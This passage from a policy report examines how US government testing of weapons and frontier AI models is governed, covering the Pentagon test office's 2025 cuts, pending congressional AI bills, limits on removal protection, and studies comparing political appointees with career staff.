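On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowing the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. A president must give Congress reasons for removing a director, but Hegseth could remove most of the staff without triggering that requirement.

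Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cuts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian positions by unit, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit for a fall from 126 positions to 30. The figure of 126 may include positions missing from GAO's list. By any of these counts, the office lost more than 60% of its civilians, though it has since regained some positions.

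Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had earlier run the Pentagon's weapons buying, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense. He thought it added value but was "burdensome". William LaPlante, the Biden administration's head of acquisition, worried that without the office nobody would keep the services and their contractors honest about their tests. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted it would fail at its mission. He suspected officials wanted to field projects such as the Golden Dome missile defence system before testers could find problems.

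GAO's June 2026 audit supports many of the critics' concerns. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The remaining staff took on more programmes, sometimes in areas they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth had stopped the work of the contractor that managed the database. Smaller secure workspaces made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

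Much of this evidence comes from interviews with staff, who have an interest in having more colleagues, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught. But such a flaw would be hard to identify if nobody had tested for it. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, so there may be no independent finding on the rifle to suppress.

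The office also lost its senior career deputies. GAO found that they had provided continuity when administrations changed and had given the office more equal standing with the generals and admirals running weapon programmes. Without them, even a determined director would find it harder to win arguments.

In December 2025, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, confirmed that the director could hire federally funded research centres, and limited cuts to seven testing programmes until September 2027. Lawmakers also ordered a report on how the cut had affected testing, but enforcement has been weak, and the office missed the deadline and had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Quade's annual report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual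 Report* (2026), is dated March, although the law required it by January 31. The staff cut may have contributed to that delay, as may the government shutdown the previous autumn.

### Does independent testing delay weapons?

Programme managers have complained for years that the office demands too much testing too late. They pay for most of the tests, and a new requirement just before a production decision can disrupt their schedules. Military officials also told GAO that the office sometimes took too long to approve test plans, and that its senior staff occasionally rejected plans their subordinates had accepted.

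GAO's 2015 audit found that serious disputes with the office were uncommon. Military officials reported significant disputes on 42 of the 454 programmes, or about 9%, that the office had overseen in the previous five fiscal years. GAO examined ten of the worst cases and concluded that the office had valid concerns in all of them. Most of these disputes had only limited effects on cost and schedule.

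Three cases were expensive or disruptive. The Navy faced an estimated $320 million to $470 million in extra costs to test a destroyer's missile defences on an unmanned ship. The department spent about $491 million on better electronic warfare testing for the F-35 and other systems. A test of how a new aircraft carrier would withstand an underwater explosion threatened to delay its deployment by one to six months. The test director's office feared that postponing the test would leave the Navy less time to fix any weaknesses before building more carriers.

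Other evidence suggests that testing is seldom the main cause of delay. An assessment that the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays. The office's own study of 78 programmes that year put the average cost of operational testing at about 1% of a programme's total cost. But neither finding rules out serious delays in individual programmes, and the office had an interest in finding that its tests were cheap.

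The services can save time by avoiding the office. A fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition falls outside the office's formal mandate, and Warren and Norcross cite GAO's finding that it oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026. Some of the office's staff feared that the services were using this route to escape testing requirements. GAO has instead recommended saving time by involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as a design develops.

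The office has also produced quicker, provisional findings when troops needed equipment urgently. A past director's account for DOT&E describes more than 20 early fielding reports to Congress from 2009 onwards, based on whatever data were available. An AI testing centre would also need to produce quick, provisional findings, because a 12-month delay like the helmet programme's would be longer than many models stay in use. CAISI and UK AISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 was one such finding.

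## What the bills in Congress would change, and what the law allows

A statute requires the Pentagon's test director to report to Congress, but no statute does the same for the government's tests of AI models. Several bills would change that, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release.

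### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. It does not address the under secretary's term, qualifications, Senate confirmation or grounds for dismissal. When a statute does not address removal, American courts normally assume that whoever appoints an official can also dismiss them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore fire the under secretary at will, without giving Congress a reason.

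The under secretary would write rules and license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. A developer would have to hire one if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's safety plan, governance and risk controls were adequate. It would send the report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, and certify that it had omitted nothing material.

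The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material only to protect things such as trade secrets, security or privacy, and must describe and justify each kind of cut. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask the under secretary to review a cut they think is too broad. The bill doesn't specify what the under secretary must do after agreeing that a cut is too broad, though a company that breaks the publication rule faces fines of up to $1 million a day.

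Under these rules, the commerce secretary would no longer control whether the verifiers' reports are published. An instruction like the one CAISI received in June 2026 would not stop the reports, because the companies publish them and participating states receive them separately. But the developer would be the first to cut material from the reports, and outsiders could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get the full text from the government, because the bill exempts that text. CAISI's own reports would be no better protected than before, since the bill gives the centre no role.

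### An emergency order, applied to Fable

The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control.

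The secretary must put the factual basis and main reasons in writing. The bill calls this statement a finding, but it combines a technical result with a decision to act. The secretary must also prepare a separate technical assessment, but only if the secretary has already published methods that bear on the question. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can act without the under secretary's agreement.

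Every restriction has to start with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can issue a final order, based on the written finding, only while the provisional one is in effect. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The secretary must publish final orders but doesn't have to publish provisional ones. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

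The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. If Lutnick had imposed them through a provisional order, they could have ended before he had to publish anything or defend himself in court. But he would have had to tell Anthropic what created the risk, what would fix it, and what conditions would end the order. Congress would have received a copy, with the preliminary reasons, by June 15. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen all the information he relied on, although Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer.

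The bill would also make this section the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an export-control letter based substantially on such a risk. Officials might still be able to use the export rules if they cited a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access.

### The November revision and state laws

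Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, but the full text was still unpublished a week later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do and override weaker ones. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and report that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

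The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose test results or submit to outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. If states can require more disclosure, the public has a source of findings that no federal appointee controls. But developers may then have to follow several sets of rules, which is the usual argument for a single federal standard.

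The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

The June draft would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A statute would make it harder to abolish the centre or change its duties by announcement, but the secretary could still dismiss the director unless the law restricted dismissal. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none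 of it had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Licensing, resident testers and the NSA

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, the White House denied that companies needed its permission. Under a licensing law, officials could no longer deny this, and a company could point to the approval it was waiting for. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on private verifiers for testing.

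The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the bill on November 19 and were still seeking comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would remove the veto companies have under voluntary testing, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

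The draft would also let CAISSI make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The centre would then both measure models and regulate the companies that make them, which could give it the influence it lacked during the Fable affair. But its department would also base orders on its findings, so the secretary would have more reason to care how the testers worded those findings.

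Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the resident testers would probably begin work around July 2028, six months before his term ends. Until then, the secretary could halt a model with no resident testers in place.

The table compares the bills. The entries for the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI are based mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and the last row is based mainly on MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A dash marks a point that the main source does not cover.

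| Bill | Who is in charge | Who assesses | Who can restrict a model | What the public or Congress receives | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary; silent on term, removal and Senate confirmation | Licensed private verifiers, hired by developers | Commerce secretary alone | Developers publish redacted reports within 30 days; Congress gets emergency orders within 3 days | Provisional orders last up to 45 days; final orders last 90 and are renewable |
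| FRONTIER Act, November revision | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The government | – | – |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | – | Approval must come before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government testers inside companies | Commerce secretary | Companies report incidents and disclose more | Most measures start after 18 months |
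| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department writes the rules | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | – | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with findings less directly. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast, so an alarming test result alone would not trigger that power.

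Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework rather than a bill. Under her framework, NIST would write safety standards, and government and independent experts would both test AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She may chair the committee from January, so her preference for involving both groups in testing could matter more than some of the finished bills.

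### A 60-day limit on reviews

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

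Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, hands over its model eight weeks, or 56 days, before its planned launch. A review that finishes on day 30 doesn't delay the launch. If the NSA takes the extension and finishes on day 60, Larch launches four days late. If Larch instead hands the model over three weeks before launch, the delay is nine days, or 39 with the extension. Companies therefore have a reason to hand models over early, which testers need.

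Sixty days should also be long enough for serious testing. By UK AISI's estimates, automated tests and manual probing would fit into the first 30 days, even if done one after the other, and the extension would leave about a month for a full misuse exercise.

The limit covers only the review, so the total delay could be longer. If the NSA recommended on day 58 that Larch build a stronger filter against hacking requests, Larch would generally have to build it before launching. Each substantial modification to the model would also require a new review, so three in a year could mean up to 180 days of reviews, although Larch could do other work on each version in the meantime.

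The deadline gives officials who would rather not see an unwelcome finding a reason to delay, because Larch can release the model on day 60 and the finding may never be made. An official who wants to hold the model back has to finish the review and make recommendations before then. If the time ran out without a finding, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had found nothing, run short of testers or stopped on purpose. Congress could make delay less attractive by requiring the agency to send congressional committees whatever results it had at the deadline.

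### Licensed private auditors

One advantage of a verifier outside government is that no president can dismiss it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

The July FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers accountable mainly through their licences. If a model that a verifier had approved was found to fail the bill's safety standard, the under secretary would have to revoke the licence, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses. But the bill would make them immune from lawsuits, including those brought by victims of a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious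 injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

The licence also lets an appointee put pressure on a verifier. The under secretary must revoke it if technology has made the firm's methods obsolete, and a hostile official could interpret that ground too broadly to punish the firm for an unwelcome report. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences but does not make their advice binding.

Developers could pressure verifiers too, because they choose and pay them. For a separate yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the result. It leaves most of the equivalent rules for verifiers to the under secretary. Under the bill, GAO, Congress's audit office, would also report each year on how independent the verifiers are.

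The verifiers would have to judge whether a risk is acceptable as well as measure it, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm can test whether a filter stops an attack, but deciding how much risk to accept for a useful product is the kind of judgment that the National Research Council assigned to risk managers in 1983. The bill would give part of that judgment to a contractor, whom neither voters nor a president can remove.

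Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. But it also warns that a requirement for government review is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and the centre's budget is small.

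Private verification would be slow to start as well. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers already covered would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the first suitable licence were issued on the day the rules were due, those developers would have until around the end of June 2028. That is about as long as the SAFE AI Act's delay.

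The White House is moving sooner with voluntary audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in September that provides for internal and external auditors. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants Congress to require audits of every frontier developer. A legal duty would keep the audits going if a company lost interest or a later president abandoned the accord.

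### Can Congress protect a testing chief from dismissal?

Protection from being fired at will would help a director refuse to change a finding, but the Supreme Court has sharply limited Congress's power to give agency heads that protection. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that if a single person heads an agency with significant executive power, the president must be able to fire that person at will. The next year, in *Collins v. Yellen*, it applied the same reasoning to the head of a housing finance agency.

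A 1935 precedent about the Federal Trade Commission gave members of commissions more protection from dismissal. That precedent was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose after Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of the causes listed in the law. That September, the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, and heard arguments in December.

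The ruling in that case matters less for these bills than it would for a plan to create an AI commission. If Slaughter wins, commissioners could keep their protection from removal, but a single official with the power to block models would not gain it. If Trump wins, a commission would no longer be an alternative. Either way, Congress could not safely rely on removal protection for the person who decides whether models are released.

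Courts are more likely to uphold protection from dismissal for a director who only tests and reports. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld limits on dismissing an independent prosecutor, partly because the prosecutor was a subordinate officer with narrow duties. *Seila Law* did not overturn that exception. It might cover a testing director appointed by the commerce secretary, especially one who could not license companies or give them orders. By the same reasoning, the regulatory powers that the SAFE AI Act would give CAISSI make its director harder to protect from dismissal. The exception is narrow, though, and the Court could eliminate it by adopting a broad view of presidential power.

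Congress could also assign some of the testing to GAO, which is part of the legislative branch. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress cannot give the power to carry out laws to an officer it can remove, so GAO could not block a model. It could still test one and publish the result if Congress gave it testers and required companies to give them access. GAO has less technical experience with frontier models than CAISI, so it would work better as a check on CAISI's findings than as a replacement for CAISI.

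Requiring the president to explain a dismissal is constitutionally safer but hard to enforce. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them.

### Career staff and Schedule Policy/Career

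The engineers who run tests depend on different protections. Ordinary career employees who have completed probation can generally appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employment disputes. Employees lose that right when their jobs are moved into Schedule Policy/Career, and the administration plans to move about 50,000 jobs into that category. The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect in March, but a job moves into the category only when the president orders it.

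The rule covers positions that influence policy. The administration argues that officials in these positions should not be able to obstruct an elected president, and says it will still hire and dismiss them on merit rather than political loyalty. Unions and other opponents sued, arguing that the rule removes protections Congress gave career staff.

It is unclear whether any of CAISSI's testers would be included. Someone who counts how often a model completes a simulated attack does not make policy in any normal sense. A research lead who decides which result should trigger action comes closer, as does a manager who drafts recommendations for the secretary. Such leads and managers are also the most likely to argue with an appointee about wording.

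Congress could pass a law stating that staff who design, run or report on model tests do not hold policy positions and keep their right to appeal, and a personnel rule could not override it. The July FRONTIER Act contains no such clause. Even if it did, a secretary could reassign testers or abolish their jobs, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did with most of the Pentagon's test office.

### Safeguards that do not depend on keeping someone in office

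A legal duty to publish passes to each new director. To be useful, the law must name the document, the official who must release it and the date, and it must give someone the power to enforce the duty. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers sue over unauthorised restrictions, but gives members of the public no similar right when the secretary fails to publish a final order.

A duty to publish can't cover every result, because some are properly secret. Reports to Congress can fill that gap if the committees receive the text when the secretary does. The emergency-order section of the FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring reports that are unclassified as far as practicable and allowing a classified annex. But the secretary writes those reports. The law would better protect technical staff if it also required the secretary to attach their original assessment unchanged.

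Another of Moran's bills would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The reports would cover evidence that a model can improve itself or help with cyberattacks, so a developer's own test results could reach Congress even if CAISSI published nothing.

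Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make officials send reports to Congress before their superiors can review them, arguing that such laws interfere with the president's control of the executive branch. The Pentagon's test director has nevertheless had to report to the defense secretary and Congress at the same time. Simultaneous reporting is easier to defend because the secretary can still disagree in writing and decide what to do.

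With outside auditors, the government would not hold the only copy of the evidence. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep the full reports and supporting material for at least five years. A congressional committee that suspected an official of misrepresenting a report could subpoena the original from the company or the verifier without first having to overcome a claim of executive privilege.

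Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Associated Press reports that some sceptical Republicans might help, but that Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry. A short provision requiring test results to be published or sent to a committee would be easier than a licensing system to add to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

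## Appointees or career staff: the arguments and the studies

The bills in Congress would mostly leave the power to restrict AI models with the commerce secretary, a political appointee. Whether appointees should also control the findings is part of a much older argument. Until 1883, American politicians could give most federal jobs to their supporters. That year, the Pendleton Act created a civil service hired on merit, and politicians have argued ever since about which jobs should be filled that way. Lewis (2024), a political scientist's review of the research, puts the number of federal political appointees at about 4,000. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred.

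### The case for political control

Voters can remove a president, who can remove an appointee, so appointees are indirectly accountable to the public. Voters have no such control over a career scientist who buries or exaggerates a result. Lewis finds near-consensus among scholars that appointees move agencies' policies towards what the president wants, so this accountability works reasonably well for decisions. It works badly for findings, because voters can judge a decision to release a model only if they learn what officials knew about it, and an appointee can withhold that information. Voters also weigh many issues at once, so an election is a weak punishment for withholding one report.

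Appointees at the top of a department can see intelligence and diplomatic reports that most testers can't. They may know that a foreign government is trying to steal a model, or that publishing a result next week would upset a negotiation. This is a good reason for someone with the right clearances to read a finding before publication. But career officials at the intelligence agencies hold those clearances too, so the need for a security review doesn't settle who should do it. Foreign policy is a better argument for appointees, because weighing an ally's goodwill against a public warning is a political choice. Foreign policy concerns could justify delaying a report, but not changing its description of what the model did.

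Appointees are also better placed to make other departments act. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued during George W. Bush's presidency that appointees have a vital role that most career executives would not relish. A testing centre's director cannot order the Treasury to warn banks about a model, but a cabinet secretary can ask the Treasury secretary directly. This argument is strong, but appointees can do this without controlling the findings, as long as they receive them promptly.

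Another argument is that technical staff are not neutral either. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that build such models, as Collin Burns had before he worked briefly at CAISI. Testers might be lenient with a former employer, or share its belief that AI is unusually dangerous and interpret ambiguous results as evidence of danger. Appointees could correct for these biases, but they have industry ties of their own. According to the Associated Press, the first AI advisers of Trump's second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists with expertise in technology investments. Conflict-of-interest rules would therefore have to cover both groups.

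### The case for technical control

An appointee with no training in AI can't easily tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the testers set up its tools badly. That is a strong reason to let technical staff decide the content of a finding, but it has much less bearing on the release decision.

Career staff also normally stay longer than appointees. A centre that tests one model after another needs people who remember how they ran the last test, because otherwise a change in method can look like a change in the model. AI testing bodies may benefit less from this than older agencies, because they are only about three years old and companies can hire away their best people by offering far higher pay.

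Technical staff also have less to lose than a minister from an embarrassing headline, but they have some reason to err towards alarm. An alarming result can help their centre ask for money, and they will take the blame if they miss a dangerous ability.

Companies and allied governments may trust technical staff more than political appointees. Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and have reason to worry if an office that might punish them also controls the results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. But companies also want to deal with someone who can approve a launch. OpenAI's chief executive took GPT-5.6 to the commerce secretary as well as to CAISI's testers.

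### Scores for 614 federal programmes

Political scientists have tested some of these claims on ordinary government agencies. No study covers AI evaluation bodies, which are too few and too new to compare statistically. None of the studies below measures how often officials change or withhold technical findings, or whether political control makes people less likely to believe those findings. David Lewis, who wrote the 2024 review, is also an author of several of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

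Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used scores that the Bush administration's budget office had given to 614 federal programmes. For each programme, agencies and budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results. They turned the answers into a score out of 100, with results counting for half. Lewis then found out who ran the bureau responsible for each programme.

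Programmes run by career managers averaged 69.6 points, those run by Senate-confirmed appointees 63.5, and those run by political appointees in the senior executive service 58.7. After Lewis controlled for the programmes' type, size and political origins, those under appointees still scored five to six points lower. This gap is modest, roughly the difference between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

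Two differences between the managers seem to account for most of the gap. Career managers were more likely to have already worked in the bureau they ran (71%, against 25% of Senate-confirmed appointees), and this experience was associated with about five extra points. They had also been in their jobs longer, 38 months on average against 20, and each additional ten months was associated with about two extra points. Appointees had far more business experience, but this made no measurable difference. An appointee who knew the bureau and stayed for several years would probably do nearly as well as a career manager. This suggests that turnover may have been CAISI's main management problem in 2026, when it had three heads between April and July.

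Programmes whose bureau chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career managers and appointees. But only 7% of the observations involved a fixed term, and Congress may have granted such terms to bureaus that were already easier to run.

Presidents might also send appointees to the hardest programmes, which would make the appointees look worse than they are. Lewis checked for this statistically and found no reason to abandon his main estimates. He also considered whether Republican appointees wanted Democratic programmes to fail. If that explained the gap between appointees and career managers, the gap should have shrunk when he left out programmes created while Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House, but it widened. The evidence is weaker for the verbal grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", that accompanied the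 scores. Those grades showed no clear difference between the two groups once he included all his controls.

Programmes whose managers had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher on having a clear purpose and a sensible design, but no higher on planning, management or results. The higher scores support the idea that appointees are good at turning politicians' wishes into a workable aim.

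Later work has broadly confirmed the gap. According to Lewis's 2024 review, it persists when researchers use only the scores that senior executives consider valid, and it is largest for appointees who came from the president's campaign. Lewis also concludes that agencies need some appointees in order to perform well, and that nobody has established how many is best.

### Vacant posts and agencies out of favour

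Posts that need Senate confirmation are often vacant, and Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) studied the effects of these vacancies in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*. In 2020 they asked senior federal executives to rate the agencies they worked with most, and combined 4,555 ratings into estimates for 142 agencies. They found that, on average, the Senate-confirmed post closest to each agency had lacked a confirmed holder for 18 of the 42 months since Trump took office in 2017.

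Each year that an agency went without a confirmed head was associated with a performance rating about 0.15 points lower, on a scale where the best and worst agencies were 3.4 points apart. Most of the harm seemed to come early in a vacancy. Only 9.1% of the executives completed the survey, and agencies that were already struggling may have had more trouble filling the top job. However, Republican and Democratic executives largely agreed about which agencies performed well.

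The study partly supports the case for appointees, because agencies with a confirmed head did better than those with a temporary one, who is often an experienced career official. It also shows a drawback of requiring confirmation. Richardson and colleagues suggest that permanent career managers might do better in posts that stay vacant for years. The Senate does not confirm CAISI's director, so the study applies to the centre only by analogy. Still, an acting director who also runs NIST has little time for long-term planning.

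Career staff can also struggle for political reasons. In a 2024 conference paper, *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, Krause and Lewis followed 139 agencies from 2002 to 2022. Agencies whose missions conflicted with the president's goals performed worse than those whose missions matched. The difference appeared only after a president's first year, and then grew. They suggest that outside groups stop cooperating with such agencies, and that employees who embrace the president's goals may damage their careers. So rules that protect testers' jobs and reports would not be enough to keep a testing centre effective if the White House had turned against it.

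Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Appointees turned over when the presidency changed parties, but the civil service showed almost no such cycle. Both Republican and Democratic civil servants performed worse under a president from the other party, which the researchers attributed to lower motivation, not sabotage.

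Most of these studies describe a government with fewer appointees in its scientific agencies than it has now. The Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced* counts seven appointees without Senate confirmation at the National Institutes of Health, which had none for much of 2009 to 2021. The CDC had one such appointee from 2009 to 2018 and now has 12. In *The politicization of federal leadership*, the same group reports that the number of career officials in the senior executive service has fallen by 30%. The older estimates may therefore understate the effects of political control today, which nobody has yet measured.

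### Do political offices answer more slowly?

In *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, Abby Wood and David Lewis (2017) measured how quickly agencies respond to requests by sending the same two Freedom of Information Act requests to 132 federal agencies on the same day in May 2011. One asked for a log of the previous year's requests. The other, more sensitive, asked which requests political appointees had personally looked into or helped to decide. The law gives agencies 20 working days to make a determination. After a year, the agencies had filled 74% of the requests.

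Agencies that handled such requests in the office of their politically appointed head took an estimated 38 days to confirm receipt, compared with 20 days at other agencies. They also seemed slower to supply the records, but that difference could have been due to chance. Agencies in the Executive Office of the President took about 34 days longer to supply records than independent commissions did. A House committee chairman had requested nearly the same logs a few months earlier, and agencies that handled requests in the head's office also answered him about ten days later than the others did.

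Agencies took about nine days longer to answer the sensitive request. This extra delay was no greater in the more political agencies, though it should have been if appointees were slowing replies to protect themselves. The more political agencies' replies were not clearly worse, either. Wood and Lewis therefore suspect that political offices neglect routine work or manage it badly. They acknowledge that their request may not have been sensitive enough to attract an appointee's attention.

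For an AI testing centre, the study suggests that moving clearance closer to a political office could delay findings by several weeks, even if nobody there wanted to suppress them. But copying a log is a routine chore, and a president's staff might deal with an alarming result about a new model within hours. Wood and Lewis also had only two requests per agency and only five agencies in the Executive Office. The more political agencies may differ from the others in ways Wood and Lewis did not measure.

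### What federal employees report

According to Lewis's 2024 review, federal employees surveyed in agencies with more appointees report less of what researchers regard as good management, such as clear goals and communication, and have a lower opinion of their leaders. Executives who see their agency as more politicised also say they invest less in developing expertise.

Such surveys record only what people perceive. *Personality Traits and Agency Politicization* (2026) used a 2022 survey of 1,306 federal employees and found that their personalities affected how much political control they perceived. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, mattered most. Two testers could therefore describe the same conversation with an appointee differently, so a written record of requested changes would be better evidence than either account.

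Political control may also affect whether good staff stay. *The interactive effects of professionalism and politicization* (2025) found that employees in more professional agencies were more engaged and less inclined to leave, but these benefits were weaker where appointees made up a larger share of the staff. This matters for a centre that already competes with AI companies for people.

### What state revenue forecasts show about mixed control

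Many people would prefer staff to control the findings and appointees to make the decisions, much as the EU separates its food safety opinions from decisions about products. The research most relevant to mixed control is on tax revenue forecasts. Like a finding, a forecast is a technical statement that politicians may want to influence, but it has the advantage that everyone later learns how accurate it was.

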